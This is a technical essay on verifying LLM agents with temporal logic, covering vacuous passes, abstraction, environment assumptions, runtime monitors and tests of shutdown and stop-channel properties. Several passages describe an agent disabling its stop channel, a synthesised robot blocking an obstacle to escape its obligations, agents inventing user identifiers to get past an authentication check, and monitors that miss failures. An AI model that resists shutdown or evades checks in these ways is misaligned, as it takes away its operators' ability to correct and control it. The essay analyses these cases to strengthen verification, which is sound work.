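2. The strictest possible replacement is "false". AG (asked → false) says the same as AG ¬asked, "no request ever arrives".
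3. If AG ¬asked is true, the original requirement is true whatever replaces AF off, so the agent satisfies it vacuously. If it is false, the counterexample is a run in which a request arrives.

For a subformula under an odd number of negations, the engineer uses "true" instead. The condition "asked" is such a subformula, since p → q means ¬p ∨ q. Replacing it gives AG AF off, "the agent always switches off eventually". The two tests find different problems:

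| Agent | AG ¬asked | AG AF off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its channel is dead from the start. | true | false | vacuous, because no request arrives |
| It always switches off after its last deletion, asked or not. | false | true | vacuous, because requests make no difference |
| It obeys every request, but may kill its channel. | false | false | not vacuous |

The agent in the last row passes both tests although no request can reach it at 1D. One run with a request is enough to pass the tests, but an operator needs a request to be possible from every state in which the agent is on.

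Vacuity checks also miss the do-nothing agent if the specification contains only plain bans. Replacing "backup" with "false" in AG backup gives a false formula, so "backup" affects the result and the check does not flag the formula. The result also depends on how the engineer writes the ban. AG (deletes → authorised) is vacuous for the do-nothing agent, but the equivalent ban written with the single label "unauthorised deletion" is not. AG EF off is never vacuous in this sense, because AG EF false is false in every system, but it can still be true for a bad reason, such as a possible power failure.

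*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) reports that researchers in Haifa typically saw 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. An engineer who looked only at failed checks would have missed all of these problems. The data come from one company's chip projects in the 1990s, so the share of vacuous passes for AI agents could be quite different.

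### Kupferman and Vardi's generalisation

The Haifa algorithm applied only to a restricted set of formulas. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the idea to all of CTL\* and examined each subformula. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe the aim as finding requirements that an engineer could strengthen without making them fail.

If each subformula occurs once, the whole search for vacuity takes about as long as one ordinary check multiplied by the length of the formula. *LASA* (2025), which uses a language model to write security requirements for chips, draws on Kupferman and Vardi's theorems for this search. If a subformula occurs several times, deciding whether it affects the truth of a CTL formula is co-NP-complete.

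Kupferman and Vardi also use the checker to produce an interesting witness, a run that satisfies the requirement and on which every part of the requirement matters. The engineer writes a formula describing such runs and has the checker try to prove that none exists; the counterexample it returns is the witness. For the response requirement, the witness is a run on which the agent receives a request and then switches off. An engineer who sees the request arrive in an odd way, or always in the same state, may find an error in the model that the result "true" alone would not reveal.

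Repeated subformulas need more care. For example, AX off ∨ AX ¬off means "it is already settled whether the agent is off next". It is true at 1D, whose only next state is 0D, and it stays true if both occurrences of "off" are replaced with "true" or both with "false". A test that tries only these two constants would therefore report vacuity. But the formula is false at 3L, where the agent may or may not be off next, so "off" matters.

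Gurfinkel and Chechik solve this with a new fact x. They split every state into a copy where x is true and a copy where it is false, let every step lead to both copies of its target, and replace the subformula with x. At 1D, AX x ∨ AX ¬x is then false, because one copy of 0D has x and the other does not, so the test correctly classifies the formula as not vacuous. For universal requirements, this test is in the same complexity class as the original check, but for CTL in general, detecting vacuity under their definition is EXPTIME-complete.

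Some requirements are vacuous in every system, so an engineer can find the problem before building a model. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* shows that these are the requirements that have a simpler equivalent. "The agent always switches off eventually, and every request leads to off" is an example, because the first half implies the second.

### Vacuity that an engineer wants

The Haifa group's experience suggests that every vacuous pass deserves attention. However, in *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues cite later studies in which verifiers did not consider every detected vacuity a problem. They add that checking some definitions of vacuity takes heavy computation, so a user may wait a long time for results of no interest.

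Repair rules for agents show why both observations can be right. The rule AG (cut → AX reported) requires the agent to report a cut channel in the next step. If a supervisor prevents cuts, the trigger never arises and the rule holds vacuously, as its author hoped. The rule is still worth having in case the supervisor fails, and the engineer can test it by removing the supervisor from the model. Stop requests are different because the operator wants them to be possible. The specification should therefore list which triggers must be able to arise, and a vacuous pass is an error only for those.

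### When the model is an abstraction

The claim that the trigger never arises is universal, so proving it for an over-approximating model also proves it for the agent. The claim that the trigger can arise is existential and doesn't carry over, because the model may include behaviors the agent lacks.

Gurfinkel and Chechik prove the general version, that if an over-approximation satisfies a universal requirement vacuously, so does the concrete system. Their proof adds the free fact x to both models, which preserves the simulation between them. The requirement with x in place of its irrelevant part is universal and true of the abstract model, so it is also true of the concrete one.

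A requirement can pass non-vacuously on the abstraction but only vacuously on the real agent. Suppose the real agent's request channel never works, and the abstraction merges all states in which the agent is on. The merged state "on" includes unreachable states with a working channel, so it has a step to "asked", and from there the agent goes to "off". The checker confirms AG (asked → AF off) and finds a path with a request, so it reports a non-vacuous pass. The requirement does hold for the real agent, as certified, but the request occurs only in the abstraction.

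| Result on the over-approximation | Conclusion for the agent |
|---|---|
| No run contains the trigger. | The trigger never arises, and the requirement is vacuous. |
| Some run contains the trigger. | The trigger may or may not arise. |

This gap is easier to close than the one for AG EF off, because the checker returns a specific path to the trigger. The refinement procedure of Clarke and colleagues can test that path on the concrete model and split abstract states if the path is spurious.

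A test on the real agent can also show that the trigger is possible. An operator sends one stop request and checks that the agent's log records its arrival. The engineer needs both this test, to show that a request can arrive, and the proof on the abstract model, to show that every request leads to off. An under-approximation can replace the test if one of its runs contains the trigger, since all its runs are real. If none does, the modeller may have forgotten to include it.

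### Winning by making the assumption false

Many guarantees depend on an assumption about the environment, such as "if the tools respond, the agent finishes". As a condition on runs, this has the form A (assumption → guarantee). An agent can satisfy this formula by delivering the guarantee or by making the assumption false.

Suppose the file-deleting agent has to report through its stop channel when it finishes, but the developer promises a report only if the channel stays live while the agent is on. If the agent disables the channel at 2L, the assumption is false on that run and the agent does not have to report. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, and then injures one.

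Vacuity detection catches this only if the agent always kills its channel at 2L. Then no run has both a finished task and a live channel, so the part about reporting makes no difference. But a single run in which the agent keeps the channel and reports is enough to make the pass non-vacuous, even if the agent kills the channel and stays silent on all the others.

The problem is well known in reactive synthesis, where a tool constructs a system from assumptions and guarantees. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with a robot and a moving obstacle in a maze of six cells. The robot has to visit two opposite corners infinitely often. The specification assumes that the obstacle, which is another robot, visits the other two corners infinitely often and so keeps clearing the way.

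A good strategy is to wait until the obstacle has passed and then move on. The synthesis tool slugs found a different strategy, in which the robot moves into the obstacle's lower corner once the obstacle has left it and stays there forever. The obstacle can then never return, which makes the assumption false, so the robot satisfies the formula without doing its job.

### Remedies

One remedy, which Bloem and colleagues trace to work by Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli among others, changes the meaning of "if" so that the system must keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. This rules out a system that violates a guarantee first because it can later force the environment to violate an assumption.

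Their example is a system that must grant every request in the next step. The environment must keep sending requests but may not repeat one before a grant. If the system never grants anything, the environment can never send a second request, so it violates the assumption that it keeps sending them. Under the stricter reading the system loses, because it misses a deadline before the environment has violated its assumption. But if the guarantee is only that a grant comes eventually, the system can again win by never granting. A liveness guarantee is never violated at a finite point, so the system does not violate its guarantee first.

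The stricter reading does not help with the stop channel either, since the agent itself breaks the assumption before any report is due. The assumption "the channel stays live" depends partly on the agent, so it needs to be replaced with "nothing except the agent disables the channel", which concerns only the surroundings. An agent that disables the channel must then still send the report. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, likewise look for assumptions that constrain only the environment and are as weak as possible.

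Another approach checks the specification before anyone builds a system. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, call a specification non-well-separated if a system can satisfy it without delivering the guarantees, by preventing the environment from meeting the assumptions about it. They compute strategies for doing this and find a minimal part of the specification that causes the problem. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes related checks that find the positions from which a system can falsify a safety assumption and detect assumptions that serve no purpose.

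A stronger condition, assumption compatibility, requires the environment to be able to meet its assumptions whatever the system does. In the notation for strategic ability, this is ⟨⟨environment⟩⟩ assumption. It rules out the trick completely, but Bloem and colleagues consider it rather strong. For example, it would reject the maze because the robot can always block the obstacle, even though the robot has a good strategy.

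Another approach keeps the specification and restricts the system. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, synthesise "kind" systems, which never prevent an assumption from being satisfied. Majumdar and colleagues require a system to be non-conflicting, which means that at every point in a run, the environment can still satisfy its liveness assumptions. For the maze, their algorithm produces the strategy in which the robot waits its turn. If the environment meets its assumptions whenever the system lets it, both the assumptions and the guarantees hold. The algorithm's worst-case running time is quadratic in the size of the game, as it is for the usual method.

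Non-conflictingness is a possibility requirement. For a single assumption that p happens infinitely often, Majumdar and colleagues express it as AG EF p. This has the same form as AG EF off, so it has the same problem with abstraction. An abstract model that omits the robot's position contains a path on which the obstacle reaches its corner, even if the real robot has parked there. An engineer needs must-transitions to certify non-conflictingness, or can replace it with a stricter universal requirement. For the stop channel, "the agent never disables the channel" is universal and is enough to close the loophole.

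### The position of the "if"

Two formulas with assumptions look similar but behave differently under abstraction:

| Formula | Meaning | Carries over from an over-approximation? |
|---|---|---|
| A (a → b) | Every run that satisfies a also satisfies b. | yes |
| (A a) → (A b) | If every run satisfies a, then every run satisfies b. | no |

The upper formula is an ordinary condition on every run. The lower formula has a quantifier in its "if" part, and moving negations inwards turns the whole formula into E ¬a ∨ A b, which means "some run violates a, or every run satisfies b". An over-approximation may satisfy this by adding a spurious run that violates a.

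For the file-deleting agent, let a be "eventually done or off" and b be "eventually done". Every run of the agent satisfies a, but a run on which the operator switches it off early violates b, so (A a) → (A b) is false. The three-state abstract model has a spurious loop at "work" that violates a. This makes A a false and the implication true, so the checker issues a false certificate. A (a → b) is false for both the agent and the abstract model, because the run that goes straight to off satisfies a and violates b.

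A verification script can accidentally implement the lower formula, which hardly anyone would write deliberately. This happens if the script first checks whether the model always satisfies the assumption, and skips the guarantee as "not applicable" if it doesn't. A spurious violation of the assumption then makes the script skip the check that would have found the real error. The script should instead check the guarantee on every run that satisfies the assumption.

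### Deleting what the assumption excludes

A modeller may also build an assumption into the model by deleting the behaviour that the assumption excludes. The first step of Chatterjee and colleagues' algorithm computes an assumption of this kind by removing a minimal set of the environment's moves from the game. The second step adds fairness conditions to some of the remaining moves.

Suppose the modeller assumes that nobody stops the file-deleting agent while it is working, and so removes the steps from 3L, 2L and 1L to off. The checker then confirms "eventually done". This proves that the agent finishes if nobody stops it while it is working, but the agent does not always finish. The smaller model leaves out some of the agent's runs, so the simulation theorem applies only to runs on which the assumption holds throughout. If the final report omits the assumption, readers will think the certificate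 covers the real agent.

Deletion can also remove the states an operator most needs to know about. A modeller who assumes that no file holds the channel's configuration will delete the step 2L → 1D, which gives the five-state model that wrongly certifies AG EF off. Abstraction does not repair this, because merging the smaller model's states may add other behaviour but need not restore the missing step.

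Vacuity detection sometimes reveals that an environment assumption has removed runs. If the assumption removes every stop request, all requirements about stop requests become vacuous, so a vacuous pass can point to a problem in the environment. In the extreme case, two assumptions contradict each other, so no run satisfies both and every guarantee is vacuously true.

A safer method is to keep the excluded steps and add a flag that becomes true when the assumption first fails. The engineer can then check the guarantee on runs where the flag stays false, and the result carries over to the agent with the condition written into the formula. The flag also lets the engineer check what happens after the failure, for instance whether the agent halts within n steps. However, the model is larger, and the engineer has to describe behaviour that nobody expects.

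### When the assumption turns out to be false

According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, which the testers had wrongly believed were isolated from the internet. Even a correct proof that the models could attack only simulated targets in an isolated environment would not have applied to any of these runs.

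When a requirement is an implication, any behavior satisfies it once the assumption is false. Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with a flight control system that must work if fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the system may stop serving all of them and still satisfy the formula. A sensible system would ignore the extra planes or respond a little more slowly.

Bloem and colleagues describe several stronger requirements. A designer can rank outcomes so that keeping the guarantee always counts as better than breaking it, even after the assumption has failed. Alternatively, k-resilience requires the guarantees to hold as long as at most k violations of safety assumptions occur between violation-free periods that are long enough for the system to recover. Bloem and colleagues conclude that every approach they reviewed falls short of at least one of their goals, which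 include cooperating with the environment and trying to meet the guarantees even when success is not certain.

An operator can also monitor the assumption while the agent runs and stop the agent if the assumption fails. A monitor for "no connection leaves the sandbox" has to observe the connections themselves, because a setting that reads "isolated" may be wrong. A liveness assumption, such as "the tool eventually replies", needs a deadline before a monitor can check it.

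## Which forms are written for LLM agents, and what their models can certify

People who write requirements for LLM agents seem to use few of the available forms, judging by one detailed specification. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) defines 30 properties for systems in which several agents share a task, and 28 of them are universal.

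The example is a financial planner that a user asks to create a budget and invest $1,000. A host agent receives the request, and its language model splits the work into sub-tasks and records which depend on which. The host then passes the sub-tasks to other agents or to tools. Of the 30 properties, 16 concern the host agent and 14 concern a single sub-task as it moves through states such as "ready", "dispatching", "in progress" and "completed".

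| Form | Host agent | Sub-task | Total | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safety | 5 | 8 | 13 | A sub-task starts only after those it depends on are complete. |
| liveness | 9 | 6 | 15 | Every user request eventually gets a response. |
| existential | 2 | 0 | 2 | Some run reaches a reply to the user. |

Allegrini and colleagues also use other headings, including completeness and fairness, and the properties under those two also have the form "if this happens, that eventually follows". The two fairness properties require outside agents and tools to respond eventually, which the host cannot enforce and which Allegrini and colleagues call an assumption. A checker should therefore treat both as environment assumptions, since otherwise a tool that never replies would count as a fault in the host.

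None of the 30 properties concerns what an operator can force, what anyone knows, or how two runs compare. Allegrini and colleagues do not report running a model checker on either of their models. In their case study, they match properties to the points where an attacker might interfere, and they leave checking real code to future work.

### "Always possible" written as EF

Both existential properties begin with the words "It is always possible to reach a state". In one, the host agent replies to the user, and in the other, its language model builds a plan. But the formulas are EF reply and EF plan, with no AG in front, so they require only that such a state be reachable from the initial state. A host that answers one request and then hangs forever satisfies EF reply, although no reply is possible once it hangs.

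The English version, AG EF reply, would follow from the other properties if users could always send another request. From any reachable state, some run would then lead to a request, and every run from there leads to a response. But that assumption, AG EF request, is itself a possibility requirement and is not on the list. EF reply is still useful as a vacuity check on the property that the host replies only after starting every sub-task.

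None of the 30 properties requires cancellation to remain possible. Five mention the "cancelled" state, but only as one of several permitted outcomes or as a state that a sub-task never leaves. Deleting every step into "cancelled" from a system that satisfies all 30 leaves the 28 universal properties true as long as every state still has a next step. The two existential properties also stay true if a run without cancellation reaches a plan and a reply. A system that nobody can cancel may therefore meet the whole specification.

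Read literally, the properties even forbid cancellation in some states:

| State of the sub-task | What must follow |
|---|---|
| awaiting dependencies, all of them met | eventually "ready" |
| ready, and needs an outside agent or tool | eventually "dispatching" |
| dispatching | eventually "in progress" |
| retry scheduled, and the policy permits it | "dispatching" in the next step |

A cancelled sub-task stays cancelled, so it can never reach the state that the liveness properties require. For these properties to hold in the financial planner, a user who changes their mind while the investment is ready for an outside agent would have to wait until it is in progress to cancel it. Allegrini and colleagues probably didn't intend this, because they write that a user can cancel at various points. The liveness properties should instead require "eventually dispatching or cancelled", as one of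 their other properties already does. An operator who wants cancellation to stay available also needs AG (unfinished → EF cancelled), or an invariant that every unfinished sub-task accepts a cancel command.

### Translating requirements into logic

Language models also make errors when they translate English into logic. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing requirements on LLM agents in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. They searched six databases in May 2026, and one reviewer screened the 71 records found. A repeat search in September returned only 13 of the 38 studies, along with ten earlier papers that the first search had missed and three reviewers judged eligible. The review is therefore a sample of the field. Of the 38 reviewed studies, 13 use temporal logic as their formal basis and only one uses a probabilistic method.

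The review reports results from Planetarium, a benchmark for translating task descriptions into PDDL, a formal planning language. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, produced well-formed PDDL in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. A verifier would accept nearly all of GPT-4o's translations as input but would check the wrong problem in most cases.

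Newer models do better on a related task. In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models to translate safety rules for household robots into LTL, and tested whether each formula was logically equivalent to a reference formula. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded in 84.5% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 76.4% and GPT-5.5 in 71.4%. These three models made no syntax errors, so a parser would not have caught the wrong translations. Some rules, such as "it must always remain possible to switch the stove off", cannot be expressed in LTL.

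Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of nine main claims with GRADE, a system developed for medical evidence. They rate two claims "Moderate" and seven, including the Planetarium figures, "Very Low", the lowest rating. A "Very Low" rating means that larger studies are likely to find substantially different numbers. GRADE's usual standard for observational studies would lower the two "Moderate" ratings to "Low" and leave the others unchanged.

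### Trees of sampled runs

Even when the formula is right, the meaning of a "safe" verdict depends on the model the tool checks. SENTINEL tests robots in a household simulator. It runs each task five times, merges the recorded runs into a tree and checks CTL formulas on that tree.

If the tool merges runs only where their beginnings match, every branch is a run that the simulated robot took. The tree is an under-approximation of the simulated system, so any violation it contains is real. But even if all five runs are safe, another run may contain a violation.

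If the robot breaks a rule in 10% of its runs, five independent runs will all be safe 59% of the time. At a 95% confidence level, five safe runs show only that the rate of violations is below about 45%. To bring this limit down to 1%, a tester needs about 300 safe runs. Zhan and colleagues state that their method detects violations and does not guarantee safety. They consider full model checking infeasible here because realistic scenes have too many states and nobody has a tractable probabilistic model of what a foundation model will output.

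The violations SENTINEL finds can help improve the agent. In one experiment, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 revised its behaviour in response to feedback. Its safety score rose by 10.8% with SENTINEL's counterexamples and by 5.2% with feedback from a second language model acting as a judge. The judge misjudged nearly 83% of the unsafe runs, either labelling them safe or attributing the failure to the wrong part.

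A possibility requirement changes its meaning on a finite tree. The last state of a branch has no successor, so EF off is true there only if the agent is already off. AG EF off is therefore true of the tree exactly when every recorded run ends with the agent off. The formula is false for an agent with a perfect stop channel if nobody ordered a shutdown during the tests. Testers who end every run by switching the agent off make the formula true, even if the agent might disable its stop channel on the next run.

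### A Markov chain learned from logs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses recorded runs to predict new ones. An expert chooses some yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is an abstract state. The tool then counts how often one abstract state follows another. In the paper's example, 31 of 184 steps from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" lead to "stove on", a probability of about 17%.

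The result is a Markov chain, a transition system with a probability on every step. While the agent runs, a model checker uses the chain to compute the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If that probability falls below a threshold, the monitor warns or stops the agent. In tests with household agents, warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept task completion at 80% of its original rate. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but lowered task completion further.

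A chain that makes useful predictions may still be unsuitable for a proof. Suppose an engineer learns a chain from logs of the file-deleting agent, using only the facts "work", "done" and "off". In every log, the agent deletes its three files without receiving a stop order or killing its channel. Each log has two steps from work to work and one from work to done, so the learned chain stays at work with probability 2/3 and moves to done with probability 1/3.

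This chain lacks the step from work to off, which never occurred in the logs, so it is not an over-approximation. It also does not record how many files are left, so it allows four or more work states in a row and is not an under-approximation either. It puts the probability that the agent finishes within three steps at 1 − (2/3)³, about 70%, although the agent did so in every log.

To establish that the chain is an over-approximation, the engineer would have to show that the logs contain every possible initial state and step at the abstract level. Wang and colleagues fill some gaps by adding one imaginary observation of each step that the expert considers possible. But their algorithm includes only abstract states that appear in the logs, so the chain still omits any unsafe state that was never recorded. For driving, they propose plain frequencies instead, which give an unobserved step zero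 probability.

The probabilities can also mislead when the chosen facts leave out something important. Suppose one folder in ten contains the stop channel's configuration, and the agent always kills the channel when it works on such a folder. If the abstract states do not record whether a folder contains the configuration, the chain gives every task a 90% probability of staying safe. A monitor with a threshold of 80% then never intervenes, even in tasks where the agent is certain to kill the channel.

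Wang and colleagues prove that, with enough logs, the chain's estimate is probably close to the true probability. They assume that the real system is itself a Markov chain over the same abstract states, so that the current facts alone determine the odds of the next step. The theorem covers errors from having too few logs, but not from choosing the wrong facts. In their driving tests, which did not involve an LLM, they deliberately collected only 30 runs per scenario, well below the number needed for certification. A verdict of "99% safe" therefore means about 99% of runs should be safe if they resemble the logged runs, the facts are sufficient and the estimates are accurate.

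A Markov chain also models an operator's option to press stop as a random event, whose frequency comes from the logs. In a finite chain where off is permanent, AG EF off (a path to off always remains) is true exactly when the chain eventually reaches off with probability 1. Each step of such a path has a positive probability, so the chain will almost surely follow one at some point. The chain therefore cannot represent an operator who could always switch the agent off but never does.

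*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) computes an upper bound on the probability of a violation without assuming that uncertain facts are independent. For example, suppose an email leaks data if its attachment is sensitive and its recipient is an outsider, and each has a probability of 10%. If the two facts are independent, the risk is 1%. But if the attachment is sensitive exactly when the recipient is an outsider, the risk is 10%, so a sound upper bound must be at least 10%. The bound is still only as reliable as the probabilities supplied for the individual facts.

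### Checking each action as it happens

Runtime rule checkers do not need a model of what the agent may do later. AgentSpec, one of the tools in the survey, lets developers write rules that block, log or redirect an action. Dantas and colleagues report that it prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by code agents. Like any monitor, AgentSpec gives a verdict only on the current run so far.

*MENTOR* (2026) describes a checker that also helps the agent finish its tasks. It checks the order of tool calls against LTL formulas and their arguments against separate constraints. It blocks the agent's final "done" call while the task is incomplete, and when a safe call makes no progress, it suggests one that would. Blocking the "done" call enforces a safety property, that the agent never stops before the task is complete, but the agent may still run forever. Since the task and some tool outputs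 are in ordinary language, a second language model has to label them, and a wrong label can lead to a wrong verdict.

Blocking unsafe actions may leave few tasks completed. Dantas and colleagues describe a study that tested a checker on τ-Bench, a benchmark where agents carry out transactions for users under explicit policies. The checker blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the checker blocked an action, the agents tried other ways to proceed, such as inventing user identifiers to get past authentication.

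This result comes from two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and nobody has replicated the exact figures. The survey rates the certainty of the result as Very Low. Another tool in the survey, Agent-C, steers the language model towards a permitted call while it is generating a forbidden one. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task utility from 66.1% to 70.6%. How much enforcement lowers task utility may therefore depend largely on whether the agent gets a workable alternative when the checker refuses an action.

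### Allowing the language model any output

A sound abstraction of an LLM agent has to include everything the language model might do. Several recent works achieve this by assuming nothing about which output the model will produce. AgentVerify, for example, treats the language model as a source of arbitrary choices inside a finite state machine, and checks LTL requirements on memory, tool use and human approval.

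*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies the same idea to skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts an agent can load. It models the tool calls the language model can emit and what scripts do after a call launches them, but not the language model's internal state. Its only assumption about the runtime is that it can intercept every tool call before the call reaches an outside interface. The aim is to prove that a skill stays within its permitted capabilities, which is a safety property.

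To allow for any output, *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) represents the language model as an arbitrary function that takes a prompt and some definitions and returns a program. Such a function always gives the same answer to the same input, but a real model may not, unless developers store and reuse its earlier replies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), whose theorems concern information flow, lets the reply also depend on whether the call is the first, the second, and so on. A theorem about all such functions covers every sequence of replies the model could give.

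In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), an agent reads its decisions from a stream that may come from a language model, an ordinary algorithm or a person. A proof that holds for every possible stream remains valid if the developer replaces the language model.

Suppose a language model controls the file-deleting agent. The agent's runtime provides one tool, which can delete any of the three files, and blocks calls that would affect the backup or the stop channel. The runtime checks for a stop order before each call and while it waits for the language model, and it carries out the order itself. In the any-output model, the language model may make any permitted call or do nothing.

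| Requirement | Result on the model | What follows for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never deletes the backup. | true | It holds, because the model includes every call the agent can make. |
| The agent eventually finishes. | false | Nothing, because the real language model may always finish. |
| The agent eventually finishes, is off or reaches a time limit. | true, if the runtime enforces the limit | It holds, though the agent may do no useful work. |
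| Some run finishes the task. | true | Nothing, because the real language model may never make the right calls. |
| Off always remains reachable. | true | It holds, because the runtime provides the step to off in every state. |
| The operator can always force the agent off. | true | It holds if the operator can always send a stop order. |

The last two certificates need a runtime that works as described, but not the language model's cooperation.

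The properties of Allegrini and colleagues divide in a similar way. Ordinary code in the host can enforce the 13 safety properties whatever the language model outputs. But the property that the language model eventually builds a plan fails on an any-output model, because there the language model may produce unusable plans forever. An engineer can still certify that every request gets a response if the host returns an error after a fixed number of failed attempts and calls to outside agents and tools have time limits. The two existential properties need evidence from the real system, and a single successful run from the initial state would establish both as written.

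When developers fix a workflow in advance, a checker can use the workflow's graph. AgentProof extracts such graphs from four common agent frameworks. Dantas and colleagues report that 55% of the 18 workflows tested failed a policy requiring human approval. The check is sound for universal requirements if the graph contains every route the workflow can take, but it does not cover plans that an agent invents while it runs. The any-output model covers those plans because it allows permitted tool calls in any order.

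An any-output certificate also remains valid after retraining or a successful prompt injection, as long as the tools and runtime stay the same. However, the check ignores how well the language model was trained. If the runtime offers an unrestricted command line, the permitted calls include commands that delete the backup or disable the stop channel, so the checker reports a violation even if the model would never use them. The developer can restrict the command line and check again, or leave it unrestricted and rely on tests of the model's behaviour, which cannot rule out a violation on an untested run.
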